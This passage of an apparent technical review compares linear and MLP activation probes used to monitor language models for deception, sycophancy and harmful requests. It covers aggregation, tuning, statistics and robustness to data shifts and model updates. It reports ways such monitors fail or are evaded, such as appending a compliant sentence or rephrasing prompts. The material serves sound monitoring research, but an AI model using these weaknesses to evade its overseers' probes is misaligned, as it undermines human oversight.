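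McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared several aggregation rules for detecting high-stakes conversations, where a model's actions, such as giving investment advice, could have serious consequences. Bajwa and Poesio report that attention, softmax and mean aggregation worked best, while using only the last token consistently did poorly. The stakes often depend on the whole conversation, so a probe that reads a single token can miss important context.

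Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and attention aggregation for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. Their attention probe uses a learned query to weight the tokens and a linear classifier to score the weighted average. It has no MLP, so it tests learned aggregation without a hidden layer.

On high-stakes conversations unlike the training data, logistic regression with the mean had an AUROC of 0.774, the attention probe 0.755, and the two last-token probes 0.687 and 0.686. The attention probe, which learns its token weights, was slightly ahead on held-out conversations like the training data, at 0.996 against 0.993, but that advantage did not carry over to the new conversations.

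For sycophancy, the fixed rules ranked in the opposite order. On held-out examples, the last-token probes did best, with an AUROC of 0.976 for difference of means and 0.975 for logistic regression. The attention probe scored 0.974, and both probes that used the mean across tokens did worse. The same three probes led on a new set of arithmetic questions, where difference of means on the last token scored 0.879.

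The change comes from the form of the replies, most of which consist of a fixed phrase followed by an answer that either repeats the user's mistake or corrects it. Averaging dilutes the answer with words that every reply shares. In one example, the attention probe gave 38% of its weight to the repeated answer. But Bajwa and Poesio did not check separately whether their probes could distinguish sycophantic from honest agreement, so some of this success may come from detecting repetition.

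The results for deception depended on both the fitting method and the tokens used. Across two new test sets combined, logistic regression scored 0.722 with the mean across tokens but only 0.571 with the last token. Difference of means scored 0.696 on the last token, so that token contained useful information.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues found a larger advantage for the last token in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026). They used a difference-of-means probe on Llama-3.2-1B to detect violations of written rules in 20 areas, such as data protection. Each text contained a rule and a case, and they removed the field that stated the legal outcome.

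| Tokens used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over the response | 0.932 |
| Maximum | 0.885 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |

Using the mean over all tokens instead of the last token lowered AUROC by 0.099, and the loss was statistically significant in 15 of the 20 areas. Extreme length doesn't explain the loss, since no text was longer than 512 tokens. Using the mean over the response recovered most of the loss, which suggests that much of it came from including irrelevant tokens.

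0.5 is too low a baseline for these scores. Sadhu and colleagues chose the best layer on labelled validation data, and this choice alone raised the average AUROC of a random direction to 0.714. A classifier that used only the words in the text reached 0.896, higher than the AUROC from taking either the maximum or the mean score over all tokens.

A probe that reads only the last token is also easy to manipulate. Adding one sentence in a compliant tone to the end of a text made the probe miss 72.4% of the violations it had previously caught. Putting an opposite verdict at the beginning had almost no effect. When Sadhu and colleagues reordered the text to end with the rule instead of the case, AUROC fell to 0.668. A high score for last-token aggregation may therefore depend on every text ending in the same way.

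### Attention and hidden layers with little training data

Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested attention on a harder kind of input in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They replaced each activation with a list of its angular distances to the activations of 600 example prompts, so that they could train a probe on one model and use it on another, even if the two models' activations had different numbers of entries.

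They trained probes on these distances to predict whether a safety classifier would label a model's reply unsafe. An attention probe did consistently worse than a linear probe that used the mean, both on the original model and on new ones. Only a small share of replies were unsafe, so the attention probe had few examples to learn which tokens mattered from. Giving the rarer class more weight helped substantially, and stronger regularization helped a little, but neither closed the gap overall. On one of the two datasets, attention came close to the mean on short replies but fell well behind on long ones.

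The poor results came from combining attention with the distance features. With ordinary activations, the attention probe performed about as well as the linear probe with the mean. Bakker and Louizos do not know whether the amount of data, the regularization or something else caused the poor results.

The same study compares a linear probe with an MLP probe when both use the mean, which the Gemini study does not do. With ordinary activations, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.965 on BeaverTails and 0.886 on ToxicChat, while an MLP probe with 64 hidden units had 0.925 and 0.835. Adding a hidden layer can therefore make a probe worse when the aggregation stays the same. Each probe had only 600 training examples, however, so these results do not show whether an MLP would help with the Gemini study's larger training set.

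### When learned aggregation helps

Learned attention is most useful when the evidence's position varies or is unknown, and when the training texts are similar to those the monitor will read. In Bajwa and Poesio's results, its main advantage over fixed rules was that it stayed close to the best one on both high-stakes conversations and sycophancy, though it didn't beat that rule by a useful margin on either. The mean did well on high-stakes conversations and poorly on sycophancy, while the last token did the reverse.

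Attention over the whole text is risky if the monitor will read much longer texts than those in training. Training on long examples can fix this, but it took a lot of compute in the Gemini study. A fixed window with learned weights inside it is an option that needs less compute, because the number of competing tokens doesn't grow with the text. Taking the highest window score still gives longer texts more chances to raise a false alarm, so the threshold needs testing on long harmless texts.

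With only a few hundred labelled examples, or very few from one class, a simpler rule is a safer starting point. The mean suits texts with evidence spread throughout, and the last token suits a fixed format where the evidence comes at the end and nobody can add text after it. If the evidence is confined to a known part of the text, such as the model's reply, excluding the other tokens may help as much as learning token weights.

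Testing whether a monitor also needs a hidden layer would require training linear and MLP probes with the same aggregation rule, for at least two rules. The most useful addition to the Gemini study would be a well-tuned linear probe with the selected probe's ten-token windows and learned weights. If it matched the selected probe on long texts, the advantage there would come from aggregation, and the MLP would be unnecessary for it.

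## Training-set size, regularization and tuning

Two probes that use the same activations and combine tokens in the same way can still score differently because of their training. One may have too little training data or poorly suited settings. Either problem can produce a gap larger than most of the gains that studies have found for nonlinear probes.

### How many texts a probe can memorize

A linear probe on a 4,096-entry activation has 4,097 parameters. An MLP probe with 256 hidden units has 4,096 × 256 input weights, a constant and an output weight for each unit, and one final constant. That makes 1,049,089 parameters, about 256 times as many as the linear probe has.

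With 1,000 training texts, even the linear probe has about four times as many parameters as examples. Requiring it to score exactly 1 on every true statement and −1 on every false one gives 1,000 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. These equations have a solution even if the labels are random, unless the activations satisfy some exact linear relation.

Thomas Cover worked out the general rule in 1965. Points are in general position if no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on for every flat surface smaller than the whole space. The number of ways a flat boundary can label N such points in d dimensions is

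2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If N is at most d + 1, this equals 2^N, so a linear probe can produce every possible labelling. Three points in a plane allow all 8 labellings, while four points allow 14 of 16. For the four conversations in the earlier example, the two missing labellings are the ones that depend on whether the signs match. With 4,096 entries, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 texts and exactly half of the labellings of 8,194 texts. Beyond that the share falls quickly towards zero.

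Perfect accuracy on 1,000 training texts is therefore no evidence that a concept is linearly decodable. It is also no evidence that an MLP probe has learned the concept, because an MLP can memorize the labels of far more texts. Eric Baum showed in 1988 that a network with one hidden layer of on-off units needs only about N/d units to produce any labelling of N points in general position in d dimensions. By that rule, 256 units are enough for about a million texts when d is about 4,000.

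When a linear probe has far more training texts than parameters, a low training loss is evidence that it has found a real pattern. Hollinsworth and colleagues average their single-layer probes only over layers where the training loss is below 0.6, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Their linear probe for Kimi K3 has 7,169 parameters per layer and about 153,000 training texts. Fitting random labels would lower its loss only to about 0.67, so a loss below 0.6 has to come from a real pattern. The MLP probe has about 1.8 million parameters per layer, so a loss below 0.6 is weaker evidence that it has found one.

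Testing a probe on held-out texts is the main protection against memorization. Some researchers also run control tasks with arbitrary labels to check that the probe is not just memorizing.

### Penalties, early stopping and input scaling

If a flat boundary separates the training texts perfectly, logistic regression has no best set of weights. Doubling every weight and the constant leaves the boundary in place but pushes each probability closer to 0 or 1, which lowers the loss. An L2 penalty keeps the weights from growing without limit by adding λ(w₁² + … + w_d²) to the loss. The strength λ also determines which of the many separating boundaries the probe learns.

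A very strong penalty keeps the weights near zero, so every text gets a probability near 0.5. If the two classes are the same size, the probe's direction then approaches the difference of means. The first step of gradient descent from zero weights also goes in that direction, so stopping very early has a similar effect. A weaker penalty or longer training lets the probe correct for features such as formality in the earlier example, but it also lets the probe fit chance patterns in the training set.

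In the medical study, the difference of means beat logistic regression by 0.070 on clinical notes, and the L2 penalty may have been too weak. A stronger penalty would have moved logistic regression towards the difference of means. Mishra and colleagues instead suggest that the penalty tied logistic regression too closely to the textbook style of the training data, but they tried only one strength. A search over stronger penalties might have closed much of the 0.070 gap and reduced the MLP probe's advantage.

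An MLP probe usually needs regularization more than a linear probe does, so comparing the two without it tends to favour the linear probe. Early stopping leaves less data for training, which matters when data is scarce. The linear medical probe trained on all 800 textbook statements, but the MLP probe trained on only 720 because the other 80 were used to decide when to stop.

The effect of a penalty depends on the scale of each activation entry. Suppose two entries are equally informative, but one typically varies by 100 and the other by 1. If the first needs a weight of 0.01, the second needs a weight of 1, and the L2 penalty on the second weight is 10,000 times as large. Rescaling every entry to the same standard deviation removes this difference.

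Rescaling also speeds up training. Singh found that logistic regression converged extremely slowly on raw activations. In the Hinglish study, Singh describes rescaling and class weights only for the linear probe. If the MLP probe was trained without them, that may have contributed to its large drop on Mistral's answers.

### Logistic regression against other classifiers on 113 datasets

The broadest comparison of classifiers comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an answer to a science question is true, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a headline made the front page. They then trained five kinds of probe on the last-token activations of Gemma-2-9B:

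- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression on the leading principal components
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the training activations closest to it
- XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees
- an MLP with one to three hidden layers.

Each method had ten settings, and validation data determined which one to use. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training texts, logistic regression most often had the highest test AUROC. This is only a count of wins, so it does not show how much lower the MLP's AUROC was.

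Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 entries, so a linear probe could have fitted any labelling of 1,024 texts. The penalty therefore mattered a great deal, and the ten penalty strengths tried for logistic regression covered ten orders of magnitude. The MLP had 225 possible combinations of settings, from 3 depths, 3 widths, 5 learning rates and 5 strengths of weight decay (a penalty similar to L2), and ten random picks cover about 4% of them. Both methods had ten tries, but the search for logistic regression was much more thorough, which may account for some of its wins.

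Kantamneni and colleagues also made the training data worse in three ways. They cut it to as few as two texts, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. They wanted to know whether these conditions favour probes on sparse autoencoder features, so the results do not show how the MLP compares with logistic regression.

When the method with the best validation score was used for each dataset, adding autoencoder probes to the five baselines brought no meaningful improvement on average at any training-set size or class balance. With the smallest training sets, most methods had perfect validation scores, so a tie-breaking rule determined the choice. In the tests with noisy labels, the validation labels were wrong too, so one autoencoder probe was compared directly with logistic regression, and logistic regression did better on average.

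Results on one dataset, CoLA, suggest that a more limited classifier can help when labels are wrong. CoLA labels sentences as grammatical or not, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of its labels. On those sentences, a classifier using a single autoencoder feature matched the vote more often than one using 128 features, and logistic regression on the full activation did considerably worse than both. A one-feature classifier has little capacity to fit the labellers' systematic mistakes. An MLP probe has more capacity than logistic regression, but this test did not include one.

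The study also shows how an unequal baseline can create an apparent advantage. When the autoencoder probes and the baselines both used only the last token, the autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they used the maximum of each feature over all tokens while the baselines still used one token. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could use attention over all tokens.

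### Settings designed for a different probe

The Gemini study's linear probe scored far below the reference logistic regression results from Kantamneni and colleagues. Kramár and colleagues trained all the study's probes for 1,000 steps with the AdamW optimizer and a learning rate of 0.0001. AdamW usually changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so a weight could move by only about 0.1 in total. In an MLP, small changes in successive layers multiply, so its score can change more in the same number of steps. A low learning rate with a fixed number of steps can therefore leave a linear probe undertrained and make the MLP look better.

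However, the two linear probes also used different tokens. The reference probe used the last token, while the Gemini study's probe averaged over all of them. The two performed about equally at recognizing short descriptions and three kinds of news, where the averaging probe scored at least 0.97. On TruthfulQA and four datasets of ethical judgements, the averaging probe was behind by 0.06 to 0.32. Many words in an article reveal its topic, but whether a statement is true or an act is wrong usually depends on the whole sentence. The averaging probe could therefore do worse on these five datasets even if both probes were well trained, and the training settings may explain less of the gap than Kramár and colleagues suggest.

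### Choosing seeds and layers

For the main cyber-misuse test, Kramár and colleagues trained each of ten kinds of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. The table shows the weighted test error of that seed, of the seed with the median validation loss, and of the seed with the lowest test error.

| Probe | Middle seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
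|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Linear, moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

Across all ten kinds of probe, choosing the seed on validation data lowered the error by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003. The choice of architecture mattered much more. Kramár and colleagues report an error of 0.064 for the mean-pooled linear probe and 0.025 for the best design, although their detailed results give 0.027 as the lowest median-seed error.

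The choice of seed can still affect which probe scores better in a close comparison. Picking the best seed on the test data would cut the attention probe's error by more than half but improve the linear probe with the mean by only 0.003. Reporting the best of many seeds therefore tends to favour nonlinear probes. The linear probe with the moving average also varied a lot across seeds, perhaps because its score depends on the highest value in a text.

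The same study includes a much larger search using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs. AlphaEvolve generated about 2,500 probe designs and kept those with low validation error. Its final design had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. The test results improved less than the validation results had suggested. Kramár and colleagues believe much of the early progress came from lucky random seeds, and they reduced the problem by running several seeds per design.

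Choosing the layer with the best score can also inflate a probe's results. Linear probes trained on randomly shuffled labels should score about 0.5. When Mishra and colleagues trained such probes, the average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer for each model and writing style averaged 0.557 and reached 0.622 in one case. Picking the layer after seeing the scores thus added about 0.07, nearly twice the gain from the MLP in that study. The effect should be smaller for probes trained on the real labels, because many layers near the best one had similar scores.

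The rule for choosing a layer can also change how well a probe appears to generalize. When Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each writing style, the linear probe's AUROC was on average 0.095 lower on the three other styles than on textbook prose. The drop was 0.080 when they used the single layer with the best average over all four styles, and 0.160 when they chose the layer using textbook prose alone, as a developer without other data would have to do.

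The medical and Hinglish studies chose the layer to suit the linear probe, while the late layers used in the harmful-request comparison favoured the nonlinear probe. To avoid both problems, researchers should use validation data to select a layer for each probe separately from the same list.

### Sampling error

A different set of test texts would give a different AUROC. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a common approximation for the standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with n₊ positive and n₋ negative texts, it is

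SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ is the estimated chance that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ is the estimated chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. With A = 0.77 and 500 texts of each class, Q₁ is 0.626, Q₂ is 0.670 and the standard error is about 0.015. The 95% interval for A is about 0.74 to 0.80.

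If two such probes had separate test sets, the standard error of the difference in their AUROCs would be 0.021, about twice a gap of 0.01. Testing both on the same texts reduces this standard error because a text that is hard for one probe is usually hard for the other. If r is the correlation between the errors in their AUROCs, the standard error of the difference is SE × √(2(1 − r)). The last column shows how many texts of each class a researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.01 at the 5% significance level.

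| Correlation r | Standard error of the difference, 500 per class | Texts needed per class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate test sets) | 0.021 | 17,300 |
| 0.90 | 0.0066 | 1,700 |
| 0.95 | 0.0047 | 860 |

The medical study held out 100 answers of each kind, so the standard error of one probe's estimated performance is about 0.033. If the estimates for two probes had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference would be 0.015. A gain of 0.037 in one model would then be about 2.5 standard errors, which would be significant in a paired test.

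A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the difference between two probes' AUROC without a formula. The researcher draws test texts at random with replacement, calculates both probes' AUROC on the same draw, and records the difference. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval. Texts that share a source should be drawn together. Mishra and colleagues kept the correct and incorrect answers to each question together when they bootstrapped single scores.

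If one class is rare, its size limits how precisely AUROC can be estimated. With 20 lies and an AUROC of 0.77, the standard error stays around 0.06 even with 10,000 honest replies.

An interval based only on test texts also leaves out the variation between training runs. Kramár and colleagues measured that variation by resampling their 100 seeds and choosing the best on validation data each time. The selected probe had a lower test error than either linear probe in every resample, but beat the final AlphaEvolve design in only 51% of resamples. The test texts stayed fixed, so we can't tell from these results whether a ranking would hold on new texts. A full comparison needs to resample the test texts as well as the seeds.

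### Designing a fair comparison

The training and test data should be split first, because near-copies of training examples in the test set can affect the result more than the choice of probe. When Mishra and colleagues tested other writing styles on questions whose textbook versions had been in training, the linear probe's average AUROC was 0.042 higher than on new questions. The MLP probe's average gain over the linear probe was smaller with this overlap than without it. Kramár and colleagues excluded 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks because the underlying request matched one in the training data.

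Suppose a researcher has 12,000 labelled statements on 30 topics, and half the statements are true. It would be better to train on 18 topics, tune on six and test on the other six than to split the statements at random, which would put every topic in both the training and test sets. Rotating the topics over five rounds puts each one in the test set once. Scores from probes trained in different rounds may not be on the same scale, so the researcher should calculate AUROC within each round and average the results.

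The linear and MLP probes should use the same activations, aggregation rule, rescaling and class weights. Tuning should cover each probe's useful range of settings about equally well, which may take more trials for the MLP. If the best setting lies at the edge of the searched range, that range is too narrow. For the linear probe, the search should include penalties strong enough to bring the probe's direction close to the difference of means.

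The researcher should repeat the comparison with different amounts of training data, for example 450, 900, 1,800, 3,600 and 7,200 statements, drawing several random samples at each smaller size. If the linear probe levels off while the MLP probe keeps improving, a single result at 900 statements would understate what the MLP can do. Such an improvement can come late, as it did for the MLP probe on Kimi K3, which gained 0.175 from the last increase in FIBS data. If both probes level off at the same score, more data is unlikely to separate them.

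For the final result, the researcher needs a paired interval for the difference between probes that resamples whole topics and includes several training runs. It also helps to decide beforehand what gain would be too small to matter. If that margin is 0.01, an interval from −0.004 to 0.007 supports parity, while an interval from −0.02 to 0.03 is inconclusive, though it also includes zero.

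## How both kinds of probe hold up on new kinds of data

A probe can fail on new data either because the model's activations no longer separate the classes or because they separate them differently from the way the probe learned. Telling these causes apart requires two experiments. A transfer test trains a probe on one kind of data and applies it unchanged to another. A separability test trains a fresh probe on the new data and tests it on held-out examples of the same kind.

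The four statements about Paris in the section on truth show how far the two results can differ. The difference-of-means probe trained on the affirmative statements scores the false negated statement above the true one, so its AUROC on the negated statements is 0. A new probe trained on the negated statements has the direction (2, −4). On the same activations, it scores the true statement 10 and the false one −10, so its AUROC is 1.

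Someone running a monitor usually cares most about transfer, because labels for new kinds of text rarely exist in advance. Separability shows whether collecting those labels would help.

### Retraining probes on altered statements

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (October 2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested separability with over 2,000 probes on ten models. They used four datasets of true and false statements or answers. To alter the data, they added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, reordered clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or machine-translated the text into French or Spanish.

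For each altered dataset, they trained a new linear probe and a new MLP probe on last-token activations from the layer that had worked best on the original text. The MLP followed Azaria and Mitchell's design.

To measure how unusual each version was, they calculated its average perplexity. For a text of N tokens this is

perplexity = exp(−(ln P₁ + … + ln P_N) / N)

where P_j is the probability that the model gives token j after reading the earlier ones. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. They then fitted a straight line to AUROC against perplexity, so a more negative slope means that performance falls faster as the text becomes more unusual.

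On Llama 3.1 8B with simple true-false statements, all methods started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The main text gives slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the MLP probe, but the detailed results swap these values, and a later sentence also gives −0.43 for the MLP. This matters little because the difference of 0.03 is less than half of either standard error. When the researchers asked the model whether each statement was correct and used the probabilities of its two possible answers, the slope was steeper, at −0.64.

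The table gives the slopes on the same statements for eight of the ten models, with standard errors:

| Model | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.47 ± 0.05 | −0.71 ± 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 ± 0.07 | −0.45 ± 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 ± 0.08 | −0.43 ± 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 ± 0.26 | −1.53 ± 0.34 |
| OLMo 7B, base | −0.79 ± 0.14 | −1.45 ± 0.18 |
| OLMo 7B, instruction-tuned | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −1.37 ± 0.17 |
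| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 ± 0.11 | −0.68 ± 0.15 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 ± 0.15 | −0.62 ± 0.20 |

The MLP probe's slope is clearly steeper than the linear probe's on four models and almost the same on the other four. Across all four datasets, it is steeper in 19 of 32 comparisons, shallower in 11 and equal in two.

A probe with a steeper slope can still be the better one. If an MLP probe falls from 0.98 to 0.60 while a linear probe falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the MLP has the steeper slope but never scores lower. The scale of the slopes is also unclear. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, but one is −5.30, and a fully standardized slope with a single predictor is a correlation, which cannot go below −1. Comparing two probes on the same model is therefore safer than comparing models.

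The table leaves out the two Gemma 3 models because seven of their eight linear slopes are 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00. A linear probe that never learned the task and always scored 0.5 would produce the same slopes, so they are weak evidence of robustness.

Negation did not lower the AUROC of either retrained probe. Typos, punctuation and reordered clauses lowered it roughly in line with the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered it more, even though perplexity hardly changed. The researchers trained and tested these probes on translated text, so the drop cannot be explained by a failure to transfer from English.

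Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training data. The MLP probe's AUROC also fell on exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly, which supports this conclusion. But some alterations may have made the labels wrong, since a single typo can turn "Iran" into "Iraq" and machine translation makes mistakes. The model may also take more layers to process unusual text, in which case a later layer could still separate true from false. Giving the probe more hidden layers would not solve either problem.

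### Testing trained probes on unfamiliar text

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that Azaria and Mitchell's MLP probe failed on negated versions of the statements it was trained on. The retrained MLP probes in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* worked well on negated statements, which suggests that the activations still separated true from false and that the original probe had learned a rule that did not generalize to negation. However, the two studies used different models. Levinstein and Herrmann tested LLaMA-30B, according to their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

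Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that trains a linear probe without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It also failed to generalize in basic ways, so hidden layers were not the only possible cause of such failures. Mishra and colleagues found a similar problem with logistic regression, which systematically rejected correct medical statements that contained an explicit negation.

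Probes for harmful requests can fail just as badly. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on seven models, trained with ordinary instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the same sources. The probes were then tested on two new sets of harmful prompts, HarmBench and AdvBench, and on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. Accuracy fell by 4 to 99 percentage points in the detailed results, although the paper gives the range as 15 to 99. The small falls were all on Dolly. On HarmBench and AdvBench, accuracy fell by at least 56 points.

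The classifier was a support vector machine. Wang and colleagues later group it with linear methods but do not state its kernel, so these results may not come from a linear probe.

Each new test set contains only one class, so accuracy measures how the probe performs at one threshold, not how well it ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. A different threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy, but not always enough. On Gemma 3 27B, one probe caught none of the HarmBench prompts while flagging 10.2% of the harmless instructions in Dolly. Any threshold low enough to catch a single HarmBench prompt would therefore flag at least that share of Dolly.

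The harmless training examples were mostly instructions, whereas the harmful ones, from ForbiddenQuestions, were questions. A probe could succeed on this data by telling questions from instructions, and would then classify the harmful instructions in AdvBench and HarmBench as harmless. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of each of these test sets correctly, so they could make the distinction that the probes had missed.

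To test for shortcuts more directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful.

On Gemma 3 4B, this test was repeated with logistic regression and an MLP probe with 100 hidden units. All the classifiers were 99% accurate on familiar data but about 23% to 30% accurate on the altered prompts. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless versions, the MLP classified 90.2% of them correctly, against 82.7% for the support vector machine. This favours the MLP, but the reworded prompts are all harmless, so a probe that flags fewer prompts of every kind would also do better.

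### How much different changes matter

Moving to a new dataset usually changes several things at once, such as the topic, the style and how the wrong answers were written. Mishra and colleagues studied some of these changes separately, using linear probes trained on textbook versions of MedQA questions. In one test, they trained the probes on seven medical specialties and tested them on eight others.

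| Change | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | −0.03 |
| New writing styles | −0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU, another exam collection | −0.12 |
| MedMCQA, Indian medical entrance exams | −0.21 |

The probes' AUROC on MedMCQA was only 0.52 to 0.60. The format of the questions does not explain this, because AUROC barely changed (from 0.561 to 0.559) when Claude rewrote 100 of them in the style of MedQA without changing the answers. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers, but they reached this explanation by elimination and did not test it.

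On 84 forum questions written by real patients, the probes' AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, but only 0.606 and 0.542 for the two smaller Gemma models. Mishra and colleagues did not report MLP results for the other exams or the forum questions, so it is unknown whether a hidden layer would have helped with the hardest changes in data.

### Keeping a probe after a model update

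A probe can also become unreliable when a developer updates the model, even if the text stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then applied each probe's weights and threshold, unchanged, to an updated model.

Most of the updates in the first nine tests turned a base model, trained only to predict text, into one that follows instructions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests. The largest rise was on Mistral-7B, from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC fell by only 0.006. Recall rose from 40% to 79%, because harmful prompts also scored higher after the update.

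Nine further tests covered later releases and training stages. The false-positive rate at least doubled in two tests and fell by more than half in one, an update to Mistral-7B-Instruct. In that test, the share of harmful prompts the monitor caught (recall) also dropped, from 74% to 37%. Checking AUROC alone would have missed this, because it only went from 0.978 to 0.973.

Suppose, for example, that harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, the same threshold flags 9.2%. If it also stretches all the scores by 20% before adding 1, the threshold flags 13.5%. AUROC stays the same in both cases because the order of the scores does not change. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores accounted for most of the changes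 in false-positive rate.

They also trained an MLP probe with one hidden layer on the same activations for the first nine tests. Its false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of them, compared with eight for the linear probe. In every test, the increase was within a factor of 1.5 of the linear probe's, and the MLP's AUROC changed by at most 0.008.

Resetting the threshold after the update worked for both the linear probe and the MLP. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold that 1% of them scored above. This returned the linear probe's average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests. The MLP's rate was between half and twice its target in all nine. The method needs no new labels, but the stored prompts have to resemble the harmless prompts the monitor will be used on. Resetting the threshold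 also doesn't guarantee that recall will return to its old level. On Mistral-7B, the linear probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

When Shire and Kim retrained linear probes on the updated models, AUROC typically changed by no more than 0.01. The updates had moved the scores without making harmful and harmless prompts much harder to separate.

### From base models to distilled ones

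Distillation, which trains a base model on text from a stronger model, changes the base model more than many updates do. Tsatsos used XSTest to train linear probes on four base models, then applied the probes unchanged to two other versions of each model, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces and the other the developer's own chat version.

Tsatsos also trained new probes on each successor, so the results include both a transfer test and a separability test. The table gives AUROC:

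| Base model | Original probe, base | Original probe, distilled | New probe, distilled | Original probe, chat | New probe, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Reusing a probe changed its AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027, but the new probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the reused ones in every case. If Tsatsos had compared each original probe only with its earlier score, reusing it would have seemed to have almost no downside.

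The probes kept working even though the difference-of-means direction for harmfulness rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Movement at right angles to a linear probe's weights doesn't change its score, so a moderate rotation reduces its performance only slightly. If the two classes form round clusters of equal width, a rotation of 30 degrees leaves cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between them. That would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The probes on the distilled models did better than this estimate, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions that did not affect their scores.

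Changing the prompts hurt the probes more than changing the model. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, the original probes' AUROC on their own base models was only 0.669 to 0.840. Moving the probes to the successor models changed AUROC by at most 0.053, and usually raised it. Thresholds carried over even less well. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful training prompts caught 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

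Tsatsos did not test MLP probes. Shire and Kim's results suggest that an MLP's ranking would survive instruction tuning, but they did not use any distilled reasoning models.

### Whether simpler probes transfer better

The usual argument for simple probes is that they have fewer ways to fit coincidences in the training data, such as the misleading product of two entries in the earlier conversation example.

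RBF kernel probes also behave poorly far from their training examples, where all the similarities approach zero. In the same example, the score is 0.75 at (1, 1) but about 0.0001 at (4, 4), even though the signs of the entries still match. A linear probe's score keeps growing in that direction, which helps only if the concept also continues that way. The score doesn't show whether it does.

On Schwarz's paired requests, logistic regression beat both the MLP and the RBF kernel probe, which gives some support to the argument for simpler probes. But the difference of means, the simplest of the four, did worse than the MLP on average, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the ranking.

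The difference of means did better on Mishra and colleagues' medical questions. When the writing style changed, its AUROC fell by 0.075 on average, compared with 0.095 for logistic regression. Most of that advantage comes from Qwen2.5-7B, where AUROC fell by 0.073 for the difference of means and 0.126 for logistic regression. On Llama-3-8B the falls were nearly the same, at 0.101 and 0.104.

A probe whose score falls less on new data is not always the better choice for that data. In the same study, the MLP had a higher average score than logistic regression in all four styles, so it would have been the better of the two for unfamiliar text. Yet under the earlier protocol its AUROC fell slightly more between textbook prose and the other three styles, by 0.058 compared with 0.053 for logistic regression.

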